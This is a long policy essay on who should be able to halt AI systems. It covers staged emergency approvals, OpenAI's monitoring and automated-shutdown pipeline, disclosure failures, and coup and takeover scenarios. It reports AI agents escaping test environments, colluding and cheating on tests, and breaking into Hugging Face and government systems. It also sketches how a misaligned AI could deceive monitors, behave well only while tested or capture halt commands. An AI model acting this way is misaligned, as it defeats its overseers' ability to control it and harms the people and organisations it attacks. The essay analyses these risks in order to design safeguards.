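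Another safeguard is to have different people order a halt and carry it out. For centuries, a consul in the Roman Republic normally appointed someone else as dictator, for no more than six months. Germany and India also had a formal separation, but it failed because Hindenburg appointed the chancellor and India's president acted on Indira Gandhi's advice. An AI agency that declares emergencies would need members whom the department enforcing the halt could not dismiss. The US proposals so far, including the SAFE AI Act's provisions for emergency orders, leave the decision to a cabinet secretary.

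Compensation would make the government pay for wrongful halts. If a company earns $1 billion a month from a model, an 18-day halt costs it about $600 million in sales. A bill that size might make officials more careful, but it might also make them hesitate when they should act. It would do little to deter a minister with a grudge, because taxpayers would pay. Compensation may be more useful for encouraging companies to report problems. The US Department of Agriculture pays farmers for birds they have to kill during bird flu outbreaks, partly so that they report infections early. An AI law could cover part of a developer's losses if it had followed the safety rules and reported the problem itself.

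### Halts needed within hours

ControlAI warns that if persuading the right people to shut down a system takes hours or days, it may already be too late. Barnett's account of autonomous models supports this, since a system that can copy itself to new servers could spread while a court was still reviewing the evidence. Requiring a judge or legislature to approve any halt in advance could therefore defeat the halt's purpose.

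But most of these safeguards can start after the halt. The June order against Anthropic came quickly enough, and what it lacked was an independent review afterwards. A law could let officials act alone at first and demand more as time passes, for example:

| Time since the halt began | Who must approve | What the halt may cover |
|---|---|---|
| First 72 hours | The official in charge | Named systems and the machines running them |
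| Up to 14 days | A judge who has seen all the evidence, including secret evidence | The same systems, if no milder measure would work |
| Up to 10 weeks | A majority in each chamber of the legislature | Other systems with the same fault |
| Longer | The legislature, by ordinary law | A general pause |

Mistakenly halting a model for three days would be expensive, and could be dangerous if hospitals or power companies relied on it. Officials would therefore need a list of essential services to keep running on older models. For most other users, three days without the model would be a minor harm compared with letting a dangerous system escape.

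Automatic expiry is also risky, because a dangerous model could restart if the legislature deadlocked. To prevent this, a court could keep a particular system offline after the wider emergency power lapsed, on proof that the system was still dangerous. The law would also have to stop officials from declaring a new emergency on the same evidence as soon as the old one ran out, much as Hindenburg reissued his cancelled decree.

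## Companies as keepers of the off switch

In the first hours of an AI emergency, the people best placed to stop a frontier model work for the company that built it. In June, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline by ordering Anthropic to do it. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). The Commission would also need the company to carry out the order.

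Companies do most of the monitoring too. Before a model's release, usually only its developer can see what it does in training and testing. A government that wants to halt a dangerous model in time therefore relies on the developer to notice the danger, admit it and act, even when acting is expensive.

### OpenAI's shutdown system

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack when working as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly looking for ways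 to cheat on the test.

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since studying the incident.

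The company described a new response system in August. On 2 September a member of Congress published a letter in which OpenAI said it was also working on automated shutdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the main steps:

1. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators.
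2. The investigators examine the model's reasoning and actions. If they find cause for concern, the system aims to send an alert within 30 minutes.
3. If a model has probably breached a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. The teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step protects against neglect by requiring staff who are unsure to stop the model. But even if everyone meets the targets, a dangerous model could run for an hour after the monitors detect the first sign of trouble. The monitoring also adds about 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that engineers are working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page. The eventual goal is fully autonomous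 shutdown for severe cases.

On 20 September, OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed after a research model contacted an outside chatbot from a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run then continued for another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models while it tested its repairs.

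In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a maximum of 35 seconds between a decision to intervene and the end of a model's output. Output also stops if the system goes down or, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), if someone tampers with it. The report adds that OpenAI's public products have separate shutdown arrangements.

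A fast switch does not help if the monitors miss the problem. Anthropic tested its own monitoring against 40 specially designed simulated attacks and reported the results with its Claude Opus 4.6 model. The monitoring missed the same half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight attacks every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Using AI to watch AI also assumes that the monitoring model is not misaligned or secretly loyal to someone.

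### What OpenAI disclosed and what others found

OpenAI has published a good deal about its failures, including the broken shutdown in September, but some incidents became public only because outsiders found them.

| Incident | What OpenAI disclosed | What came from others | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Its models' involvement, a day after it made the connection | Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days earlier | How often OpenAI's models had escaped from earlier tests |
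| Posts on a German wiki | Nothing until outsiders published their findings | Researchers found about 17,000 posts by its agents | Whether there are similar cases that nobody has found |
| Medicare portal breach, June | The breach, in an email to an Australian agency in September | The prime minister told the public, and parliament released the emails | Whether anyone will face charges |
| Attempt on a US Education Department website | No confirmation as of late September | The research group Transluce reported it | Whether the agents were OpenAI's |

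OpenAI made the Hugging Face disclosure quickly once it understood what had happened, but it had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that was.

Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat who had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for their logs, called OpenAI's answers insufficient. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) lists questions OpenAI had not answered: how many times its models had gained unauthorised internet access, whether it had told any government agency about the incident, and whether monitoring had been disconnected during earlier tests, as some reports alleged. Casar also complained that Anthropic had not revealed how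 often its internal models had left their permitted environment in the past year. Companies have a good reason not to publish logs of a cyberattack, which may contain stolen passwords and working attack methods, but that reason does not apply to a count of earlier escapes.

The Medicare case is the clearest test of how quickly a company tells a government bad news. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails that parliament released. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it.

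The email went to an address for tips from the public. It described a "security vulnerability" but did explain that an OpenAI model had used the vulnerability to read files. Services Australia did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The government said the model had not accessed any personal information.

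Some of the delay was therefore the government's fault, and its security agencies had not detected the intrusion. Without OpenAI's email, Australia might never have known about it. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting a breach nobody else had found, but it had no good reason to wait a month to warn the owner of a vulnerable server.

The wiki posts reflect worse on the company. On 5 September, a day after the researchers published their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Eleven days later it released a voluntary disclosure policy and six incident reports in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. OpenAI has since made disclosures under the policy that embarrassed it. But it still decides which incidents to report and can change the policy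 whenever it likes.

### Two resignations

Two safety specialists left the leading companies that autumn. One of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, responded to the public alarm by saying that he personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, but judged current models low-risk.

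By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports. There is evidence for both views. OpenAI had paused some of its training twice since July, at considerable cost, but both times only after its models had escaped.

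People who give up senior jobs to make such warnings probably mean them, but outsiders can't check a complaint about culture the way they could check a log. A company that loses its most worried employees also has fewer people left who might insist on a halt.

### Cutting off outside users

Companies can also switch off services that outsiders depend on. Satellite and cloud companies faced this choice before AI companies, and accounts of what they did often conflict.

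After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine's army relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian drone attack. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there and that he had refused an urgent request to switch it on, and Isaacson accepted the correction.

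In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Musk had also ordered a cut in Starlink coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. At least 100 terminals around Kherson and elsewhere reportedly lost service. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it. The evidence for this order is weaker than for the refusal near Crimea, which Musk admits, because it comes from unnamed sources. If the sources are right, one businessman disrupted an army's operation without needing approval from any public body.

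In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Nobody disputes that he lost access, but it is unclear who made the decision. In either case, American sanctions affected an official in The Hague through an American supplier. By October the court was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative.

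Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military shows how little a supplier may know about its customers. In 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Then in August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft began a new review, and in September it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

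Microsoft said its review supported parts of the reporting, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. It had examined its own business records but not the customer's files, so it did not confirm what the recordings contained. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere. One supplier's decision did not stop a customer that could find another supplier, as was also the case when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use.

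### Reasons to halt too little or too much

A company that halts its model loses sales and research time while its rivals keep working. If it carries on, others, such as Hugging Face, may suffer much of the damage, so it has a reason to halt less often than it should. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported in July that, according to some experts, OpenAI's models may have crossed a threshold at which the company's own policy required it to pause development. A company that writes, interprets and enforces such a policy can easily persuade itself that its models haven't reached the threshold.

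A company has different incentives when it decides whether to cut off a customer. One account brings in little money, but breaking sanctions can lead to enormous fines, so a cautious company may cut off people it could legally serve.

Officials don't lose sales when they order a halt and, as with licensing, have reason to be overcautious. But they may order too few halts if they want a model for the military, fear falling behind China or are close to the developer. In an August letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) complained about both risks. They wrote that the government could not be passive after OpenAI's models escaped, and that its unpredictable approach gave companies more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

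Companies have better information and can act faster, while governments have more reason to consider people outside the company. It would therefore be unwise to leave every shutdown decision to only one of them.

### Auditors, whistleblowers and shared control

Outside auditors can examine an AI company's records, but the company can limit what they study and publish. To investigate the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and read parts of over a thousand transcripts with the help of AI. They took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models for their experiments. OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

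Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future. They admit that this affected some of their editing decisions, though they stand by their findings. Even an AI auditor assigned and paid independently, like the pollution auditors in Gujarat, would need a legal right to enter a company. METR, which has documented 44 cases of misbehaving agents, wants independent researchers to lead or review the most serious investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It also wants these researchers to be able to run the models and study their training data.

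Whistleblowers can reveal incidents that an auditor doesn't know to ask about. The reports on Unit 8200 relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company. But employees can lose a lot by speaking out. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

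A California law in force since January 2026 protects some employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic dangers. It mainly covers staff whose job is to manage those risks, and it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It probably would not have protected an employee who wanted to tell Australia about the Medicare breach in August. A better law would also protect employees who report any unauthorised break-in by a model, and let them report directly to a regulator with the expertise to investigate.

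Shared control would let someone outside the company stop a model as well. OpenAI is now specifying which staff may end a run and who may approve restarting it. A board committee of the foundation that controls OpenAI reviews its safety practices, but everyone with a say over a restart still belongs to the organisation that wants to restart. A regulator could receive the most serious alerts at the same time as OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI could be required to get the regulator's approval before restarting a model that had broken into another organisation. The regulator would need a short deadline, because otherwise it could withhold approval to extract unrelated concessions.

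A single employee should be able to stop a company's own experiment, because the company bears most of the harm if the stop is a mistake. But mistakenly cutting off an outside customer can leave an army without communications or a court without email. Except in an emergency, a company should therefore have to get a second approval and give reasons and notice before it disconnects a customer that provides an essential public service.

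## When the overseer causes the catastrophe

Most misuse of a shutdown or tracking power would harm particular companies, customers or groups. But an overseer might use these powers to take control of a country, or build the system that the controls were meant to prevent.

### Why seizing power has taken many people

Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to carry out orders, and everyone else has to keep working. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Lawmakers got in and voted within three hours to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. When the armed forces do cooperate with a coup, winning votes may not save a government. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway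 Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of Chile, where President Salvador Allende's coalition increased its share of the vote to 44 per cent six months before the military overthrew him in 1973.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that AI could remove the need for all this cooperation. It focuses on AI systems that outperform the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and identifies three risk factors.

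The first is AI systems loyal to a leader. A head of state could commission drones and administrative systems that obey nobody else, and use them to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Strikes would also achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs. Plotters might not need to replace a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

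The second is hidden loyalty. Someone could train a model that appears to work normally but secretly serves one person. Because companies use existing models to build new ones, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next until it reached a model that ran military equipment. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes tests on models that researchers had given secret loyalties. Auditors who could only question the models mostly missed the loyalties, but checks on the training data reliably caught the planted examples.

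The third is exclusive access to the best models. A few executives or officials could use them to plan a coup, find gaps in constitutional law or break into weapons systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack on an automated army could take its weapons from the defender and give the attacker control of them.

Davidson does not think anyone at a leading AI company is planning a coup today, according to Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He worries more about people who want influence and gain it step by step as their AI improves. People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states have served their citizens largely because they need their work and participation. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would need its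 citizens much less, even if every official meant well.

### The engineers a ruler would still need

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security specialist Bruce Schneier doubt that rulers can escape their dependence on other people. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) explains why autocrats would like to escape it. Able subordinates are the most dangerous to a dictator, so dictators tend to appoint loyal but mediocre ones, and their states are badly run as a result. AI seems to offer both ability and loyalty. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to have AI agents run half of its federal government's operations within two years.

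But the ruler needs engineers to build, maintain and retrain these systems, and cannot judge their work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes abandoned them. An engineer who had made a deal with a rebel could delay the warning of a revolt by a few hours. Many autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will run the UAE's largest AI data centre, and the June order against Anthropic showed that the US government can cut off foreign users.

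This objection is strong for now but will weaken as AI takes over the engineers' work. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September that AI was leading more than a quarter of its research and development. Dependence on foreign suppliers also does little to restrain a US government, because many suppliers are American. And engineers who turn against a ruler may serve themselves rather than the public, as the Praetorian Guard did when it auctioned the Roman Empire to the highest bidder.

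Powerful leaders with advanced AI would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. The four scenarios below include both explanations, and each combines events that have precedents with others that are conjecture.

### A leader halts rivals' models and keeps the state's own

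1. Officials declare commercial models too dangerous and order companies to halt them. The Commerce Department did this to two models in June without publishing its evidence.
2. The government keeps its own copies running. There is a partial precedent, because selected federal agencies got Mythos 5 back before most other users.
3. The halt lasts until the government's models are far better than anything its opponents can use. This is conjecture.
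4. The leader uses those models to outmanoeuvre the courts, discredit opponents and replace reluctant officials. This is also conjecture, at least on a scale that would decide who governs.

The third step is the hardest. An 18-day halt would not give anyone much of a lead, but a year-long halt might, especially if the state used its models for AI research during that time.

Shutdown and licensing powers would help the leader in this scenario. Chip tracking would be useless, because the dangerous chips would belong to the government that kept the register. The best protection would be a rule that any halt also covers the government's own copies of a model. A leader who had to switch off the army's AI would gain much less from ordering a halt, although the army would object that it needed the AI for defence.

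Time limits that only the legislature can extend would also protect against this scenario. So would foreign and open-weight models that the order could not reach, although they would make it harder to halt a system that really was dangerous. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that armed forces buy AI systems from several suppliers, and that nobody command enough of these systems to stage a coup alone.

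### A regime uses compute monitoring to prevent any challenge

1. A government registers large stocks of chips and monitors how people use them. The Chip Security Act would start this for exported chips, but detailed national monitoring is still only a proposal.
2. A regime that controls the courts and the legislature searches the records for its opponents. Governments have often turned registries to new purposes.
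3. It cuts those opponents off from AI. Governments have done this with the internet, as Egypt did for five days in early 2011.
4. It uses its own AI to watch the population and to replace police and officials who might defect. Several governments have made a start, but none can do without people.
5. Nobody inside the country can remove the regime. This is conjecture.

Egypt's experience suggests the fourth step matters more than the third. President Hosni Mubarak resigned nine days after the internet came back. The army had refused to fire on the protesters, but an army of obedient machines might have fired.

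Officials can also resist being monitored. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. A regime would need to replace many of those officials to end this obstruction.

If a regime did manage this, the damage could be permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people had to overcome existing power structures to abolish slavery and win votes for women. Rulers with perfect surveillance and automated enforcement might have prevented both.

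Chip registers, usage monitoring and operating licences would all help such a regime. Legal limits on the use of the records would not restrain it once it controlled the courts. A switch for stopping misaligned AI would not restrain it either, because the regime's AI would be doing what its operators wanted.

As with the wartime registers, the surest protection is not to collect detailed records. Foreign suppliers could also refuse to sell the regime more chips. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia alone had 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026. But the regime's existing chips would keep working for years. If the regime were in Washington, it would have power over Nvidia, and foreign customers would risk losing their supply instead.

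### An exempt state project builds the dangerous system

1. A law restricts private AI development but exempts military and intelligence work. Most AI laws already have such exemptions.
2. The government gathers chips and researchers into a secret project. The United States did this with physicists in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A similar project for frontier AI is conjecture.
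3. Staff miss signs that a model is misaligned, and outsiders cannot see them. OpenAI missed early warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face, even though it was a private company under public scrutiny.
4. The model escapes, perhaps with access to weapons. Company models have escaped from tests, but a misaligned model in control of weapons is conjecture.
5. The people with the power to stop the project are the ones who ordered it, so they delay or deny that anything is wrong.

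The last step has a precedent outside AI. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons but secretly kept developing them. In 1979 a military facility in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and no Russian leader admitted the military's responsibility until 1992.

The Soviet programme was illegal, but a lawful project could also go wrong. In *Possible Futures*, Borretti (2026) imagines a legitimate government laboratory that uses AI to run more experiments on pathogens and accidentally starts a pandemic. The AI project could also fail through incompetence or haste.

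A pause that exempted the state would make this scenario more likely, because fewer outside researchers could spot a problem. Company licences and the AI Kill Switch Act would not constrain the project, because neither would cover an agency's own model.

Chip tracking would help the regime in the previous scenario, but it could protect people in this one. If many chips disappeared from civilian data centres, an independent inspector or a foreign government with access to the register could ask where they had gone. Inside the project, security-cleared inspectors would need the authority to cut the power without first persuading the commander.

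### A misaligned AI deceives or captures the overseer

1. The overseer uses AI to watch other AI, because people cannot read millions of records. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this.
2. The monitoring model conceals a danger, or another model deceives it. Monitors have missed simulated attacks in tests, but a monitor that deliberately misleads a government is conjecture.
3. The overseer approves a dangerous system, or halts a safe one that could have exposed it. This is conjecture too.
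4. The AI takes over the halt commands, so that nobody can stop it and it can stop others. Human intruders have taken over wiretap systems and AI agents have broken into outside computers, but an AI that captures a government's off switch is conjecture.
5. Governments come to depend so heavily on the AI that they cannot switch it off even after they discover the problem. This is the most speculative step.

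AI agents have already reached government websites, but they are far from capturing an agency. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that OpenAI's agents read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites. OpenAI found no sign that they had used credentials or changed anything. Transluce reported activity directed at other agencies, including the Commerce Department, which would hold many of the proposed AI controls. It could not clearly attribute all of this activity to OpenAI.

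Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has described how this could lead to a takeover. Rogue agents could first gain control of an AI company and its future models. If governments and armies depended on those models, the agents could then seize military power. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) replies that seizing such power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He thinks they should focus on the smaller but more immediate dangers of badly controlled military AI, partly because many of the same remedies apply to both.

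Steckler's objection applies mainly to the later steps. An AI could neutralise a regulator without defeating an army, and might only have to write reassuring reports until it was too late for the regulator to act.

Remote disabling would help the AI if it could gain access to the commands. A single central monitor would also help it, because it would have only one system to fool. Licensing tests would be useless if the model recognised them and behaved well until they ended. Monitors from several developers, keys stored on computers with no network connection, and a switch operated by hand would offer some protection. T-Mobile's staff similarly acted by hand when they cut a cable to expel the Chinese hackers.

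### Plotters who have to trust their AI

Someone who attempts a coup with AI makes an AI takeover easier, even though only the person or the AI can end up in control. A general who commands human soldiers can have officers watch one another, but a plotter who relies on AI cannot ask many people to check it, because most of them would oppose the plot. The AI would therefore gain access to weapons just as the plotter removed the people who might notice that it was misaligned. It could also let the new ruler give orders for as long as a human figurehead was useful.

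The risks of a coup and an AI takeover seem more likely to increase than to offset each other. A successful coup might make a later AI takeover less likely, because it would end the race between companies in that country and because an AI that handed power to the plotter would have shown some sign of following instructions. But the race between countries would probably continue, and an AI planning its own takeover would also have reason to hand over power at first if it still needed human help. A country that had neglected its defences against a coup would probably have neglected AI safety as well.

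Many defences work against both human plotters and misaligned models. A secretly loyal model and a misaligned one both have a hidden aim, so auditors can look for both at once. Good security stops a plotter from tampering with a model's training and makes it harder for a model to escape.

The two risks do call for different levels of obedience. A model that obeys every order is easy for its operators to correct, but it would also obey orders to help with a coup. Refusing illegal orders would make it less useful to plotters, but if it were misaligned, it might also refuse orders it should follow. A reasonable compromise is a model that may refuse to help but never resists being switched off. A leader could still replace it with a more obedient one, so people outside the leader's control need to know what rules each model follows. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share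 this information.

### What companies and foreign states could do without public oversight

If governments gave up their powers over AI, these dangers would remain, because a company or another country could gain the same advantage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually use it to gain power for themselves. They would not need a shutdown order or a chip register to do this, as long as nobody outside the company knew what the model could do.

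A foreign state might steal the technology instead. Hashim and colleagues report that in September security researchers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reached many of its algorithmic secrets. A hostile intelligence service could try the same and would not announce a success.

American oversight is not strong enough to rule out either danger. The White House's SI Force has no statutory authority, Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The companies' voluntary accord with the White House gives no public authority the power to punish them, according to Görgen (2026) in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. The task force's chair may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

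In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) gives a reason for keeping governments strong. He rates a takeover by a company's leader as less likely than one involving a head of government, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it. His estimates rest largely on intuition and assume that AI does what its controllers intend.

One of the two routes he considers most likely is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, which is an argument against a pause that binds only democracies. The other is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company, in which case the government would not want to stop the company. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) describes how closely President Trump and the AI industry have tied their fortunes together. This political and economic bet isn't evidence of a plot, but it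 makes the White House a less reliable check on the companies.

Torges also considers a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states. An international pause run by the United States and China would bring those leaders together and give them control over everyone else's AI. Other countries would therefore need a way to inspect American and Chinese projects.

Within one country, the best protection against an alliance between a leader and a company is an inspector independent of both. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want legislatures, as well as the executive, to have their own technical experts. Experts who answered to Congress could examine a company's models even if the president objected.

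## Technical designs that divide control

An inspector who answers to Congress is a weak check on a president whose party controls Congress. Some engineers therefore want to build the division of power into the chips, so that no government or company could halt other people's AI on its own. The most detailed proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned three reports on the idea, the first of which is *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

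### Proof without disclosure

In a flexHEG, a sealed case holds an AI chip and a second, smaller chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can record, encrypt and sign it. If someone tries to break into the case, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer produce signatures that others would trust. It may also destroy the AI chip by blowing a large number of tiny fuses. The designers keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

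Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, adds that the chip's owner must be able to trust the device too, and that it must not help anyone violate the owner's confidentiality. The main way to achieve this is privacy-preserving verification, which proves a claim without revealing the details behind it. Suppose a developer has promised to keep a training run below 10 units of computing:

1. Three chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 units, and each guarantee processor signs a receipt for its chip's share.
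2. The receipts travel with the partly trained model from chip to chip.
3. A guarantee processor adds them up and gets 9.
4. It signs a single statement that the run used fewer than 10 units, and the developer sends only that statement to the regulator.

The regulator never sees the model, the data or the true total. A developer could also prove that it had not carried out a secret training run by showing that permitted work and idle time account for the full capacity of its data centre. This proof covers only the chips in that data centre, so other evidence would have to rule out a hidden second data centre.

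Safety tests could work in a similar way. The device would run an evaluator's test on a developer's model and release only the score. The evaluator would not see the model's weights, and the developer could not train the model to pass the test because it would not see the questions. Engineers have built a prototype with existing hardware. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* suggests that data-centre operators could also prove that nobody had altered or sabotaged their customers' work.

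A regulator that receives only one signed sentence holds little that a spy could steal or a later government could misuse. But flexHEGs would probably still need registries. In Dalrymple's original vision, chips would enforce the rules by themselves, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. The first report calls this infeasible, at least in early versions. Nobody could be sure that the cases were perfectly tamper-proof, so inspectors would have to visit some of the chips and would need a list of owners and addresses.

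### Proofs, rules and licences

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe three ways to run such a system. The three approaches differ greatly in what they would let an abusive authority do.

In the mildest design, the chips only produce proofs for verification and never stop working. Owners know what each proof discloses and can refuse to give it. An abusive authority could still punish anyone who refused, or demand proofs about more sensitive matters, such as which texts a developer had used in training. Aarne and Petrie argue that this design adds little to a state's power, because determined states can already conduct surveillance. That seems too optimistic, because a government that can easily get reliable answers from every data centre will probably ask more questions than one that has to send auditors.

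Automatic rules block a chip from doing forbidden work, such as training a very large model that has not passed a safety test. The same rules apply to everyone, so an authority cannot openly single out an opponent. It could still write a rule that looks general but hurts one target, for example by slowing a type of chip that only one country uses. It could also enforce a bad rule everywhere with very little effort, without police or courts.

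Discretionary operating licences give an authority the most power, because it can stop a particular company's chips by not renewing their licence. The designers rely on expiry rather than a "stop" message because an owner could block the message but cannot forge a renewal. A location restriction can have the same effect, since whoever runs the landmark servers could ignore requests from one owner's chips. Chips could send their requests anonymously to prevent this, but the authority might refuse to answer anonymous requests.

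A company or state could also voluntarily lock its own chips into a set of rules for a fixed period and prove to its rivals that it had done so, perhaps in return for the same commitment from them. No outside authority would write the rules, although a powerful state could pressure a weaker one into making the commitment.

### Who can change the rules

Rules for AI chips go out of date quickly, so someone has to be able to change them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* and Aarne and Petrie examine several ways to stop whoever holds this power from abusing it, and find a weakness in each.

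**Signed updates.** *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains how the guarantee processor could accept only updates that chosen stakeholders have approved. If the United States, China and a bloc of smaller states all had to sign, a new US president could not cancel the rules alone, as one did with the 2023 US executive order. But agreement would be slow, and the government least worried about AI could block any new restriction. If a majority could change the rules instead, it might use that power against one state.

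**Expiry dates.** Chip owners might avoid stricter rules by not installing them. To prevent this, each version of the rules could expire after, say, three months, and any chip without a newer version would lock. But if governments failed to agree on an update, every chip in the system could lock. A government that had secretly learned to unlock its own chips could refuse to sign an update and so disable everyone else's.

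**Extensions.** To prevent a general lockout, a design could let some of the approvers extend the current version of the rules. If one signature were enough, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Chips could prove which version they were running, but the government might claim that any chips unaccounted for had been lost in transit. If an extension needed a majority, two of three approvers could threaten to let the rules expire unless the third met their demands.

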